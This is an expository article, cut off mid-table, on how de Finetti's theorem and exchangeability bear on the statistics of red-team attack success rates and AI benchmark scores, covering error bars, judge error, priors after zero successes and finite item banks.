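# De Finetti's theorem and the exchangeability of red-team attacks and benchmark items

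## Attack success rates, benchmark scores and what is inferred from them

De Finetti's theorem, a result in probability theory, concerns infinite sequences of outcomes whose order carries no information. Such a sequence behaves as if its members were independent draws from one unknown distribution. Statisticians rely on the theorem when they treat repeated observations, such as the results of patients in a trial, as a sample from a larger population. People who test artificial intelligence systems also rely on it, often without saying so, when they count how often a system fails or answers correctly and then draw conclusions about cases they have not tried.

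Most of these counts come from red teaming or benchmarks. In red teaming, people or programs try to make a system misbehave, for instance by getting it to comply with a harmful request. An *attempt* is one try, scored 1 for success and 0 for failure. In a benchmark, the system works through a fixed evaluation set, and an *item* is one question, task or harmful request in that set. Red-teamers usually summarise their results as an *attack success rate*, and benchmark users report the share of correct answers.

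### What a campaign or benchmark run records

Behind either number lies a table. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI measurement, describes it as a response matrix, with one row for each system, one column for each item and the result, often a 0 or a 1, in each cell. Red-team results fit the same layout, with attack prompts as the columns. For questions about dependence it helps to write the table out with one line per outcome, as in this invented extract:

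| Request or item | Writer | Time | System version | Judge's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request 14 | Participant A | 3 May, 10:02 | 1 | 0 |
| Request 14 | Participant A | 3 May, 10:05 | 1 | 0 |
| Request 14 | Participant A | 3 May, 10:09 | 1 | 1 |
| Request 22 | Participant B | 9 May, 16:40 | 2 | 0 |

The success rate for this extract, 1 in 4, uses only the last column. Any evidence that the outcomes are correlated is in the other four columns.

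In real attack records, a 0 can mean either that a judge ruled the attempt a failure or that no judge ruled on it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants attacked 13 models, making 271,588 attempts after duplicates were removed. Participants saw the system's response and then chose whether to submit the attempt for a verdict. They submitted 67,634 attempts, of which 8,648 passed, so about 204,000 of the zeros were never judged. This is probably harmless, because the prize money gave participants every reason to submit a success when they saw one.

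The success rate also depends on the denominator. Dziemian and colleagues divide successes by all attempts, which gives 3.2% over the whole competition. Dividing by submissions would give 12.8%. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports an average success rate of 12.7% for an earlier competition. That competition had about 1.8 million attempts and over 62,000 successes, a raw ratio of about 3.4%, so the 12.7% average must use a different denominator or weighting.

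The word "attack" is also ambiguous. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published rates are shares of harmful requests, and that studies differ in how they combine several attempts at one request into a single verdict. Suppose testers try 100 requests ten times each and record 30 successes. Then 3% of attempts succeeded, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once could be anywhere from 3%, if three requests worked every time, to 30%, if thirty worked once each.

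Then there is the judge, whose verdict is itself a measurement. In the 2026 competition a program checked whether the system had carried out the harmful action, and in most scenarios a language model also scored the final response against written criteria. Judges of either kind make mistakes. If α is the true success rate, the expected observed rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of true successes that the judge passes and FPR the share of failures that it passes by mistake. With a true rate of 3%, a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2%, the observed rate would average 4.6%. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which two systems have the same true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, yet the expected scores are 60% and 46%. More attempts do nothing to shrink an error of this kind.

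Published result files often lack the columns needed to check for dependence between items. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) propose a common format for evaluation results. Its optional item-level records have fields for the item's identifier, the model, the input, the output and the score. There is no main field for the item's writer, though a contributor could put the name in a free metadata field. The time stamps apply to the run or the metric rather than to individual items. Someone who downloads such a file can recompute the score but may be unable to check whether one writer's items tend to succeed or fail together.

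### Independent outcomes and exchangeable outcomes

Outcomes are *independent and identically distributed*, or i.i.d., when each has the same probability distribution and none carries information about the others. If each outcome is 0 or 1, the only unknown is the success probability p. Any particular record of n attempts with k successes then has probability p^k(1 − p)^(n−k), regardless of where the successes fall.

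Outcomes are *exchangeable* when their joint probability distribution stays the same under every reordering. *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences* (Lin, Frei and de la Peña, 2026) defines an infinite sequence as exchangeable when (X₁, …, Xₙ) has the same distribution as (X_σ(1), …, X_σ(n)) for every length n and every permutation σ. The condition concerns probabilities before anyone has seen the results, so a record in which all the successes come last does not by itself violate it.

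Three attempts can produce eight records. The table below lists them, marks which ones must be equally probable under exchangeability, and gives their probabilities in three invented situations. In each situation the average success rate over the three attempts is 30%.

- *Constant rate:* every attempt succeeds with probability 0.3, independently of the rest.
- *Unknown version:* the testers have one of two system versions, with even odds, and cannot tell which. Attempts succeed independently 10% of the time on one version and 50% on the other.
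- *Learning attacker:* the chance of success is 10% on the first attempt, 30% on the second and 50% on the third, whatever happened before.

| Record | Must be as probable as | Constant rate | Unknown version | Learning attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | no other record | 0.343 | 0.427 | 0.315 |
| 100 | 010 and 001 | 0.147 | 0.103 | 0.035 |
| 010 | 100 and 001 | 0.147 | 0.103 | 0.135 |
| 001 | 100 and 010 | 0.147 | 0.103 | 0.315 |
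| 110 | 101 and 011 | 0.063 | 0.067 | 0.015 |
| 101 | 110 and 011 | 0.063 | 0.067 | 0.035 |
| 011 | 110 and 101 | 0.063 | 0.067 | 0.135 |
| 111 | no other record | 0.027 | 0.063 | 0.015 |

Specifying the probabilities of eight records takes seven numbers with no assumptions, three under exchangeability, and one under the i.i.d. model.

When the version is unknown, the outcomes are exchangeable but not independent. One success is evidence that the testers have the weaker version, so it raises the chance of success on the next attempt from 30% to 43%. Over thousands of attempts, their success rate would settle near 10% or 50%, not near 30%. The learning attacker's outcomes are independent, but the sequence 001 is nine times as probable as 100, so exchangeability fails.

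I.i.d. sequences are therefore only some of the exchangeable ones. De Finetti's theorem shows that every infinite exchangeable sequence has the structure of the unknown-version case, possibly with many more than two candidate rates. This is why *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction* (2025) treats exchangeability as a fairly modest extension of the i.i.d. assumption, and arguably as no extension for potentially infinite sequences.

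### Three inferences from one score

Reporting that 30 of 1,000 attempts succeeded requires no probability model, because it only describes what happened. Evaluators nearly always want to infer more from the number, and what they want to infer varies.

The most modest use of a success rate or score is to measure how the system performs on this exact list of items. In *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement of its guidance on evaluation statistics, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls performance on the fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance across the wider universe of similar questions "generalized accuracy". For benchmark accuracy, the items don't need to be exchangeable with each other, because the testers have seen every one. The remaining uncertainty comes from the system, which may answer the same question differently on another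 run, so repeated runs of the same item must be exchangeable. If the system always gives the same answers, there is no uncertainty about its benchmark accuracy.

Generalized accuracy needs a stronger assumption, about items that nobody has tested. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) explicitly assumes that the questions were drawn at random from a hypothetical, infinite "super-population". The tested items and further items from the same source must then form a single exchangeable sequence, meaning that reordering the items does not change their joint probability. This assumption would fail if writers put their best ideas into the first thousand questions, or if a curator kept only the questions that an older model got wrong.

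Many readers of a red-team report want to know how the system will behave under future attacks. Predicting this from past attempts requires them to be exchangeable with later attempts by other people, perhaps against a system that its developer has since changed. Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading their rates as measures of security in deployment, since participants spread their effort unevenly over models and strategies. They describe the rates as an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability, because participants could see the conversation and knew the target action, which real attackers often would not. That bound may not hold, though, since a real attacker who knows less may have more time, or more skill than the average participant.

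Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, another chapter of the same textbook, distinguishes three ways of generalising from a sample: to more items of the same kind, to the property that people care about, such as safety, and to the conditions of deployment. A larger item pool and a tighter interval improve only the first. A tester could run a hundred thousand attempts from one team and know that team's success rate almost exactly, but still know little about any other team's.

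### The usual error bar

Many evaluations come with no measure of uncertainty. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for evaluation statistics, complains that the literature has mostly treated scores as exact measurements; in its reanalysis of one public comparison of models, a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Where evaluators do give an error bar for 0/1 outcomes, the standard choice is the binomial one, which Miller writes as

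standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n),

with p the observed share of successes and n the number of outcomes. The 95% interval is p plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For 30 successes in 1,000 attempts, p is 0.03 and the standard error is √(0.03 × 0.97/1,000), or about 0.0054. The evaluator reports 3%, plus or minus about 1.1 percentage points.

The division by n relies on the i.i.d. model. The variance of a sum equals the sum of the separate variances plus a covariance term for every pair of outcomes, and 1,000 attempts make 499,500 pairs. The binomial formula sets all of those covariances to zero. It uses only p and n, not the columns for writer, time and version, so 30 successes give the same 1.1 points whether a thousand strangers made one attempt each or one person made all of them.

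The omission can be large even when the dependence is slight. If every pair of outcomes has correlation ρ, the standard error becomes

√(p(1 − p)/n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)).

Suppose that all 1,000 attempts came from one small team, that the next campaign will use another, and that this shared origin gives any two attempts a correlation of 0.01. As an estimate of the average success rate across such teams, the 3% then carries an error of about 3.5 points either way, which is more than the estimate itself. (At that width the symmetric interval runs below zero and is no longer a sensible summary, but the loss of precision is real.)

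By contrast, the binomial error bar tends to be too wide for a score on a fixed list of questions. NIST finds this for benchmark accuracy, where the usual interval includes uncertainty about which questions the writers happened to choose. In an example of Miller's where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, the choice of questions accounts for a third of the variance, which someone interested only in the fixed list can leave out.

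Lin and colleagues describe binomial intervals as common practice in language model evaluation, but they call the underlying assumption of independence statistically implausible for benchmarks that combine many subjects, since a model that does well in mathematics will probably do well in physics. Independence is at least as doubtful for red-team data. Dziemian and colleagues report a success rate of 4.82% of attempts for one class of scenarios, with a 95% interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. The binomial formula gives an interval that narrow for about 90,000 independent attempts. But 50 participants accounted for roughly 88% of the activity in the competition, so an evaluator can probably learn less about new attackers from these attempts than from 90,000 unrelated ones.

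De Finetti's theorem justifies treating a record of 0s and 1s as draws from one unknown success rate if the results are exchangeable and certain other conditions hold, including an infinite sequence. A benchmark of a few hundred items may not meet these formal conditions. The proof can be checked without data, but it cannot establish whether a given set of attempts or items is exchangeable with the cases of interest. That is a question of fact, and the answer depends on who wrote the attempts or items, in what order, against which version of the system, and how future ones will be produced.

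## What de Finetti's theorem says and what it requires

Bruno de Finetti, an Italian probabilist, first proved the theorem in 1929 for sequences of 0s and 1s, which is the form that most red-team records take. Let X₁, X₂, … be an infinite exchangeable sequence of this kind. Then there is exactly one probability distribution μ on the interval from 0 to 1 such that, for every length n and every record x₁, …, xₙ with k successes,

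P(X₁ = x₁, …, Xₙ = xₙ) = ∫₀¹ p^k (1 − p)^(n−k) dμ(p).

*Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy* (Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis, 2024) gives the theorem in essentially this form. The integral averages the i.i.d. probability of the record, p^k(1 − p)^(n−k), over all possible rates p, weighted by the *mixing distribution* μ.

*De Finetti's theorem and related results for infinite weighted exchangeable sequences* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2023) expresses the same statement as a two-step process: a rate p is drawn once from μ, then every outcome is generated independently with that rate. This is the conditional i.i.d. model. In the earlier example with two possible system versions, μ puts half its weight on 0.1 and half on 0.5, so the integral becomes a sum of two terms. The record 001 has probability ½ × 0.1 × 0.9² + ½ × 0.5 × 0.5², or 0.103.

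### The general theorem

A judge may score a response out of ten, or classify it as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance, instead of recording a 0 or 1. De Finetti's *La prévision* (1937) extended the theorem to real-valued outcomes, and Hewitt and Savage's *Symmetric measures on Cartesian products* (1955) extended it to much more abstract ones.

In the general version, the unknown quantity is a whole probability distribution P rather than a single rate. If an infinite exchangeable sequence takes values in a standard Borel space (explained below), there is a unique distribution μ over possible Ps such that the sequence behaves as if someone drew P from μ and then drew every outcome independently from P. If each outcome is one of three verdicts, P consists of three probabilities that add up to 1. An evaluator can also treat an item and its score together as one outcome, and P then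 describes both how often each kind of item turns up and how well the system does on each kind.

### What each condition requires

The theorem requires an infinite exchangeable sequence, but the observed outcomes only need to be a possible start of one. Some finite exchangeable sequences cannot be extended this way. For example, suppose exactly one of two attempts succeeds, and each is equally likely to be the one that does. The pair is exchangeable, but no mixing distribution reproduces its probabilities.

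The joint distribution must also stay the same under every reordering that moves only finitely many positions (a finite permutation). Any such reordering can be built from swaps of adjacent outcomes, so it is enough to check that no such swap changes a probability. Weaker symmetries do not guarantee exchangeability. For example, a system that alternates between failure and success, with a fair coin toss deciding which comes first, has a 50% chance of success at every position, and its distribution is the same whether observation starts at the first attempt or the fiftieth. But the sequence 101 (success, failure, success) has probability ½ and 110 has probability zero, so the outcomes are not exchangeable.

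The last condition is that outcomes take values in a standard Borel space, which Barber and colleagues define using a separable complete metric space. Roughly, a separable complete metric space is a set with a distance between points, in which some countable collection of points comes arbitrarily close to every point, and any sequence whose terms get arbitrarily close to one another has a limit in the set. Finite sets of labels, the real numbers and finite strings of text all qualify. *De Finetti's theorem and the existence of regular conditional distributions* (2023) explains that the values in any such space can be represented by numbers between 0 and 1, so the theorem for real numbers also applies to them.

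Hewitt and Savage had asked whether the theorem needs any such restriction, and Dubins and Freedman (1979) showed that it does in *Exchangeable Processes Need Not Be Mixtures of Independent, Identically Distributed Random Variables*. Their counterexample begins with an ordinary mixture. First, p is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Then each binary digit of each number in an infinite list is 1 with probability p, independently of the others. The share of 1s among the digits of any one number almost surely equals p, so p can be determined from a single number.

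Dubins and Freedman then construct a set S of numbers with two properties. For each p, S contains only countably many numbers whose digits have a share p of 1s. Yet every event with positive probability under the original mixture includes some sequence whose terms all lie in S. This lets them transfer the mixture to S and keep it exchangeable. But the i.i.d. component with rate p gives every countable set probability zero, so it cannot be confined to the countably many numbers in S with a share p of 1s. The result is an exchangeable sequence that is not a mixture of i.i.d. sequences.

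This set will not turn up in evaluation data, because constructing it takes a transfinite series of choices. *Generalizing the de Finetti–Hewitt–Savage theorem* (2020) also extends the theorem well beyond standard Borel spaces, to a very broad class of spaces, whenever the outcomes have a *Radon* distribution. This is a regularity condition that all distributions on standard Borel spaces meet. So the doubtful conditions for evaluation data are exchangeability and the infinite sequence.

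### Why the theorem holds for 0s and 1s

The theorem has several proofs. *An elementary proof of de Finetti's Theorem* (2018) gives one for readers without much background. A counting argument shows most clearly where exchangeability is used.

Take the first N outcomes and suppose that s of them are successes. Exchangeability makes every arrangement of those s successes among the N positions equally probable. The first n outcomes therefore behave like n balls that someone draws, without putting any back, from an urn with s balls marked 1 and N − s marked 0. A particular record with k successes has probability

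[s(s − 1)…(s − k + 1) × (N − s)(N − s − 1)…(N − s − n + k + 1)] / [N(N − 1)…(N − n + 1)].

As N grows and n stays fixed, removing a few balls barely changes the urn's contents, so drawing without replacement becomes almost the same as drawing with replacement, which gives independent outcomes. If 30% of the balls are 1s, the record 001 has probability 0.175 with 10 balls in the urn, 0.149 with 100 and 0.147 with 1,000. Independent draws also give 0.147. *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1980) bounds the difference. For 0s and 1s, the bound implies that drawing with replacement instead of without changes the probability of any event by at most 2n/N, which goes to 0 as N grows.

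The evaluator does not know s, so the probability of the record is an average over the possible values of s. If R = s/N is the share of successes, then for large N this average is close to the expected value of R^k(1 − R)^(n−k), which resembles the integral in the theorem.

It remains to show that the distribution of R converges as N grows. The probability that all n attempts succeed does not depend on N, and it is approximately the expected value of R^n. So for every n, the expected value of R^n converges as N grows. Because R lies between 0 and 1, this implies that its distribution also converges, and the limit is μ.

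Gavalakis and colleagues describe the quite different, geometric idea behind Hewitt and Savage's proof. The exchangeable distributions form a convex set, so any weighted average of two of them is also exchangeable. The i.i.d. distributions are the extreme points of this set, like the corners of a polygon, and every other exchangeable distribution is an average of i.i.d. ones.

### The converse, uniqueness and the long-run frequency

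The converse is much easier to prove. Suppose outcomes are i.i.d. given p, and p has distribution μ. The probability of a record is then the average of p^k(1 − p)^(n−k) over μ. This depends on the number of successes but not on their positions, so reordering the record doesn't change its probability. As Barber and colleagues note, the converse holds for finite lists as well as infinite ones.

For infinite sequences, exchangeability and the conditional i.i.d. model are therefore equivalent assumptions. *More Uses of Exchangeability* (2009) applies this to statistical practice. Frequentists assume i.i.d. data from an unknown distribution. Bayesians add a prior over the possible distributions, which makes their model logically equivalent to assuming exchangeable data.

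The mixing distribution is unique because the probabilities of unbroken runs of successes determine it. Setting k = n in the theorem gives

P(the first n attempts all succeed) = ∫₀¹ p^n dμ(p),

which is the n-th moment of μ. Two distributions on the interval from 0 to 1 with the same moments are identical. Alam (2019), in *A nonstandard proof of de Finetti's theorem*, likewise treats uniqueness as evident from the formula and concentrates on proving that μ exists.

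In an infinite exchangeable sequence, the share of successes converges with probability 1 to a limit. The limit is random, in that nobody knows beforehand where the share will settle. Because μ is unique, it must be the distribution of that limit, and lecture notes from McGill University (2023) define the mixing distribution this way. *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (2020) gives the general version, in which the share of outcomes of any particular kind converges to the probability that P assigns to that kind.

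A single infinite record would reveal p exactly but would give almost no information about μ. Suppose a system has two versions, and attacks succeed 50% of the time on one and 10% of the time on the other. Testers who ran a million attempts on the weaker version would learn its success rate, but not the other version's rate or how often testers receive each version. To estimate μ from data, they would need records from many versions, with a fresh draw of p for each.

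### Equal success rates and nonnegative covariance

Exchangeability implies that every position has the same probability of success, because swapping two positions leaves the joint probabilities unchanged. This probability is the mean of μ, which is 30% in the two-version example. Before the evaluator has seen any results, the 900th attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. Once results arrive, the probability for the next attempt moves up or down with them.

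The covariance between two outcomes also has a simple form. Two attempts both succeed with probability p² when p is known, so without that knowledge the probability is the average of p² over μ. Subtracting the product of the two separate success probabilities gives, for any two positions i and j,

Cov(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) = E(p²) − (E(p))² = Var(p).

Lin and colleagues prove more generally that, for any outcomes with finite variance, the covariance between two outcomes equals the variance of the latent mean, which is the expected outcome given P. A variance cannot be negative, so the covariance cannot be either. So in an infinite exchangeable sequence, success on one attempt can never make success on another less likely. If the outcomes are 0s and 1s and the covariance is zero, p does not vary and the outcomes are i.i.d.

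In the two-version example p lies 0.2 above or below its mean, so the covariance is 0.04. Dividing by the variance of a single outcome, 0.3 × 0.7, gives a correlation of about 0.19. The variance of the success rate over n attempts works out as

Var(p) + E(p(1 − p))/n,

or 0.04 + 0.17/n. More attempts shrink only the second term. After 1,000 attempts, the standard error of the observed rate as an estimate of the 30% average across versions is still 0.20, while the binomial formula averages about 0.013. For someone interested only in the version under test, the first term drops out and the binomial formula is right.

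The covariance is also the same for every pair, whether the attempts are a minute or a month apart. Attempts are therefore not exchangeable if a session effect makes neighbouring attempts more alike than distant ones, even if the average success rate never changes. Lin and colleagues illustrate the sign restriction with a benchmark example. If being stronger in one subject meant being weaker in another, scores across subjects would correlate negatively, which an infinite exchangeable sequence does not allow.

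### Pólya's urn

Exchangeable outcomes can depend on earlier ones. The standard example is Pólya's urn, to which Haddad (2024) applies the theorem in *Exchangeability and a Model of Biological Evolution*. The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. We draw a ball at random, put it back, and add another of the same colour. We repeat this forever, recording 1 for red and 0 for black.

Each red draw makes the next one more likely. After one red, the chance of red rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and after two it rises to 3/4. The order of the colours still has no effect on the probability of a record:

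| Record | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 | 1/12 |
| 101 | 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 | 1/12 |
| 011 | 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 | 1/12 |

The denominators are 2, 3, 4 and so on, since the urn gains one ball per draw. The numerators are 1, 2, 3, … for successive reds, and the same for successive blacks. Reordering the draws only reorders the numerators, so a record of n draws with k reds has probability k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!, whatever the order of the draws.

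De Finetti's theorem implies that some mixture of i.i.d. sequences produces exactly these probabilities. The mixing distribution is uniform, because the integral of p^k(1 − p)^(n−k) from 0 to 1 equals the same expression. A machine that picks a success rate uniformly at random and never changes it therefore produces the same distribution of outcomes as one that runs Pólya's urn, in which each success makes later successes more likely. An observer could not determine which machine produced the outcomes, however many they saw.

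Learning by attackers can make the i.i.d. model wrong by breaking exchangeability. Pólya's urn is exchangeable because red and black draws reinforce their own colours equally. Suppose instead that the urn starts with one ball of each colour, and a red draw adds a red ball but a black draw adds nothing, like an attacker who learns only from successes. Then red followed by black (10) has probability 1/2 × 1/3, or 1/6, while black followed by red (01) has probability 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/4, so the draws are not exchangeable. Hill, Lane and Sudderth (1987) proved in *Exchangeable Urn Processes* that within a general class of urn models, Pólya's scheme is the only one that gives exchangeable draws, apart from those whose draws are i.i.d. or all the same colour.

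### No successes in 200 attempts

Suppose testers make 200 attempts and all of them fail. If they consider these attempts exchangeable with an endless series of later ones, the theorem gives them a model for predicting the later results, but they still have to choose μ. Here μ is a Bayesian prior, a distribution that describes what they believed about the success rate before the campaign.

The uniform prior treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. If the rate is p, 200 attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^200, so after the campaign the rate has density 201(1 − p)^200. The probability that the next attempt succeeds is the mean of this distribution, 1/202. In general, after k successes in n attempts, the probability is (k + 1)/(n + 2). This is Laplace's *rule of succession*, which dates from 1774. It is also the chance of drawing red from Pólya's urn after k reds in n draws.

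For a longer run of future attempts, multiply the chances of failure one by one. The next attempt fails with probability 201/202, the one after that, if the first has failed, with probability 202/203, and so on. Over 1,000 attempts the product is

201/202 × 202/203 × … × 1200/1201 = 201/1201,

because everything between the first numerator and the last denominator cancels. The chance of at least one success in the next 1,000 attempts is therefore 1000/1201, or about 83%.

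One shortcut is to plug in the observed rate of zero, which gives a 0% chance of any success in the next 1,000 attempts. Another is to treat those attempts as independent, each with a 1/202 chance of success, which gives 99.3%. The second answer is too high because all the attempts share one unknown rate. If that rate is very low, it is very low for all 1,000 attempts, which makes a complete absence of successes much more likely than if the attempts were independent.

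*J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) quotes the mathematician Augustus De Morgan making a similar calculation in 1847. If 100 instances have all turned out one way and 1,000 remain, the odds are 1,000 to 101 against all the rest turning out the same way. De Morgan admitted that this conflicts with ordinary intuition and attributed the conflict to other knowledge people bring to a new case, such as a belief in general laws.

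J. B. S. Haldane, a British scientist, put such a belief into the prior in 1932. He gave a probability of one half to the hypothesis that no exception ever occurs and spread the other half uniformly over all rates. For red teaming, the hypothesis is that attempts of this kind never succeed. The 200 failures raise its probability from 1/2 to 201/202. The next 1,000 attempts can include a success only if the hypothesis is false, so the probability of at least one success falls to 1/202 × 1000/1201, or about 0.4%.

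Other priors give answers across almost the whole range. Each row of this table uses the same 200 failures:

| Prior for the success rate | Next attempt succeeds | At least one success in the next 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0.1% to 100%, lower rates impossible | 0.59% | 94% |
| Uniform from 0 to 100% | 0.50% | 83% |
| Density proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)), which favours rates near 0 and 1 | 0.25% | 59% |
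| 1% on exactly zero, the rest uniform | 0.16% | 27% |
| 50% on exactly zero, the rest uniform (Haldane) | 0.002% | 0.4% |

The priors in the second and fourth rows differ only by a 1% probability that the system is invulnerable to this kind of attempt, but that difference reduces the answer from 83% to 27%. Two hundred failures are about 200 times as probable if the rate is exactly zero as they are on average under a uniform prior, so even a small initial weight on zero grows quickly.

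The data help little in choosing between these rows, because 200 failures are almost equally likely under a rate of zero and a rate of one in 100,000. Haldane's prior suits a mathematical conjecture, which may well hold without exception. A 50% chance of complete invulnerability is harder to defend for a language model, which often generates its responses partly at random and can receive an unlimited variety of requests. An evaluator who reports a single probability after a campaign with no successful attacks should at least state the prior.

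This sensitivity mostly disappears once successes occur. With 30 successes in 1,000 attempts, the uniform prior gives a 3.09% chance of success on the next attempt, and the prior in the third row gives 3.05%. Haldane's prior gives exactly the same figure as the uniform prior, because a single success rules out a rate of zero. A longer campaign also helps, but slowly. Under the uniform prior, the testers would need about 19,000 failures in a row to reduce the chance of a success in the next 1,000 attempts to 5%.

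### From a judgement to a model

All of these figures depend on the judgement that the 200 past attempts and the 1,000 future ones belong to one exchangeable sequence. Given that judgement, the theorem lets us use a model with an unknown success rate. The theorem cannot justify the judgement, because the first step of its proof already assumes that all arrangements of the successes are equally probable.

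The rule of succession gives 1/202 even when the judgement of exchangeability is wrong. If the 200 failures came from an attacker who was steadily improving, or if a different team will make the next 1,000 attempts, there is no longer a good reason to use that estimate.

A Bayesian who starts from exchangeability never abandons it in light of the data. After 100 failures followed by 100 successes, a uniform prior on the success rate gives the next attempt a 101/202, or 50%, chance of success, the same as if the successes and failures had come in random order. Updating changes the weights on different success rates, but under every rate the probability of a record does not depend on its order. Most people would bet heavily on another success after such a record. Anyone who would make that bet did not really regard the attempts as exchangeable beforehand, and needs a model that allows for change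 over time.

De Finetti held a subjective view of probability, in which exchangeability describes a person's state of belief and p need not be a physical property of the system. Gavalakis and colleagues note that the theorem has long served as a powerful argument for subjective probability in Bayesian statistics, because it shows how someone who begins only with beliefs about observable outcomes can end up reasoning as if there were an unknown true rate. Two evaluators can therefore reasonably disagree about whether the attempts in the same campaign are exchangeable. An evaluator who has only a list of 0s and 1s, and doesn't know how or in what order they were produced, may have no reason to treat any position differently from another. A colleague who knows that the developer patched the system after attempt 120 has reason to treat the attempts after the patch differently from those before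 it.

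## Finite sets of items

Benchmarks and red-team campaigns are finite. Some finite exchangeable sequences cannot be extended to an infinite exchangeable sequence, and for these the conditional i.i.d. model can be badly wrong.

### Two draws without replacement

The simplest such list is the earlier pair of attempts in which exactly one succeeds. The records 10 and 01 each have probability 1/2, just as they would if we drew both balls from an urn holding one marked 1 and one marked 0.

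Suppose some mixing distribution μ produced these probabilities. The record 11 never occurs, so the average of p² over μ must be zero, which requires p to be 0 with certainty. The record 00 never occurs either, so the average of (1 − p)² must also be zero, which requires p to be 1 with certainty. No distribution can meet both requirements, so no such μ exists. Diaconis published this counterexample in 1977.

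Even the nearest mixture is far from the urn's distribution. At any fixed rate p, two independent draws differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 1/2. Every mixture therefore gives a probability of at most 1/2 to the draws differing, even though the urn's two draws always differ.

### Mixtures of urns

Finite exchangeable lists do have an exact representation, but it uses urns instead of success rates. As in the counting proof of de Finetti's theorem, a list of n outcomes behaves like draws without replacement from an urn of n balls, except that here the draws continue until the urn is empty. Let S be the number of 1s in the urn, which is also the number of successes in the list. Any particular record with k successes has probability

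P(S = k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to place k successes in n positions.

The list is thus a mixture of n + 1 urns, with weights P(S = 0), …, P(S = n). The weights are unique, because only the urn with s ones can produce a record with s successes. *Definetti's Theorem for Abstract Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (Kerns and Székely, 2006) proves the same for outcomes with more than two values. In the earlier example of three attempts on an unknown system version, the urns with zero, one, two and three ones have weights of 42.7%, 30.9%, 20.1% and 6.3%.

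An evaluator can make predictions from the urns without imagining an endless supply of items. Suppose the first n outcomes of a longer exchangeable list include k successes. Comparing the probabilities of the two possible continuations gives the odds that the next outcome is a success:

(k + 1)/(n − k + 1) × P(k + 1 successes in n + 1) / P(k successes in n + 1).

If the evaluator considered those two totals equally probable beforehand, the chance of success is (k + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession again. Rougier (2015), in *Exchangeability, the 'Histogram Theorem', and population inference*, shows that if the more probable total is 1 + β times as probable as the other, the rule differs from the exact prediction by at most β/2.

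That bound is too loose for rare events. After 200 failures, the rule predicts a 1/202, or 0.50%, chance of success, while the bound with a β of 0.2 allows an error of 10 percentage points. A step in Rougier's proof is more useful because it shows that the rule's prediction is also within a factor of 1 + β of the exact one. With the same β, the chance of success must lie between 0.41% and 0.59%. Haldane's prior, which assigns a probability of one half to no attempt ever succeeding, makes zero successes in 201 attempts 203 times as probable as one. The factor is then so large that it allows almost any small prediction.

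### Extendibility and negative correlation

Konstantopoulos and Yuan (2015), in *On the extendibility of finitely exchangeable probability measures*, call an exchangeable list of n outcomes *N-extendible* if it has the same joint distribution as the first n outcomes of some exchangeable list of N outcomes. The two draws from the urn are not even 3-extendible. If they were, every pair among the three outcomes would have to contain one success and one failure. This is impossible because, with only two possible values, at least two of the three outcomes must be the same.

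Konstantopoulos and Yuan prove that, under mild technical conditions, a list is a mixture of i.i.d. lists exactly when it is N-extendible for every N. Any other list therefore has a maximum length to which it can be extended.

Correlation limits that length. If each pair among n exchangeable outcomes has correlation ρ, the variance of their sum is proportional to 1 + (n − 1)ρ, the same factor as in the earlier standard error for correlated outcomes. A variance cannot be negative, so

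ρ ≥ −1/(n − 1).

The two draws have a correlation of −1, the lowest possible for n = 2. In general, the correlation reaches the limit when the sum never varies, as with an urn that the evaluator empties. As n grows, the limit rises towards zero, which agrees with the earlier result that an endless exchangeable sequence has no negative covariances. A correlation of −0.01 is possible in a list of at most 101 outcomes. (Kerns and Székely say 100, but their inequality leaves out the case of a constant sum.)

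A list without negative correlations may still fail to be extendible. Konstantopoulos and Yuan give an example with four possible values, but three 0/1 outcomes are enough to construct one. Suppose the records 000, 110, 101 and 011 each have probability 1/4. The list is exchangeable, and any two of its outcomes are independent. If it could be extended to an infinite exchangeable sequence, zero covariance would make the outcomes i.i.d. with a success rate of 1/2, so 111 would have probability 1/8 instead of zero.

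### How closely a mixture fits part of a list

Evaluators often test a system on only some of the items in a larger stock, or *item bank*. Suppose the bank's n outcomes are exchangeable and the evaluator uses the first k. Diaconis and Freedman proved in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* that the distance between the distribution of these k outcomes and the closest mixture of i.i.d. draws is at most 2ck/n, where c is the number of values an outcome can take. For 0s and 1s the bound is

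4k/n.

They define distance as twice the largest gap between the two distributions' probabilities for any one event, so it runs from 0 to 2. Some authors, including Rougier, omit the factor of two. Halving the bound gives the largest possible error in a probability.

*Relative entropy bounds for sampling with and without replacement* (2024) provides a sharper result, which Gavalakis and colleagues review. It uses relative entropy, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. For 0s and 1s, the relative entropy is at most

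D = k(k − 1) / (2(n − 1)(n − k + 1)),

and a standard result, Pinsker's inequality, limits the distance to √(2D). The table compares the two bounds.

| Items used | Items in bank | 4k/n | Largest error in any probability, from 4k/n | Largest error, from the sharper bound |
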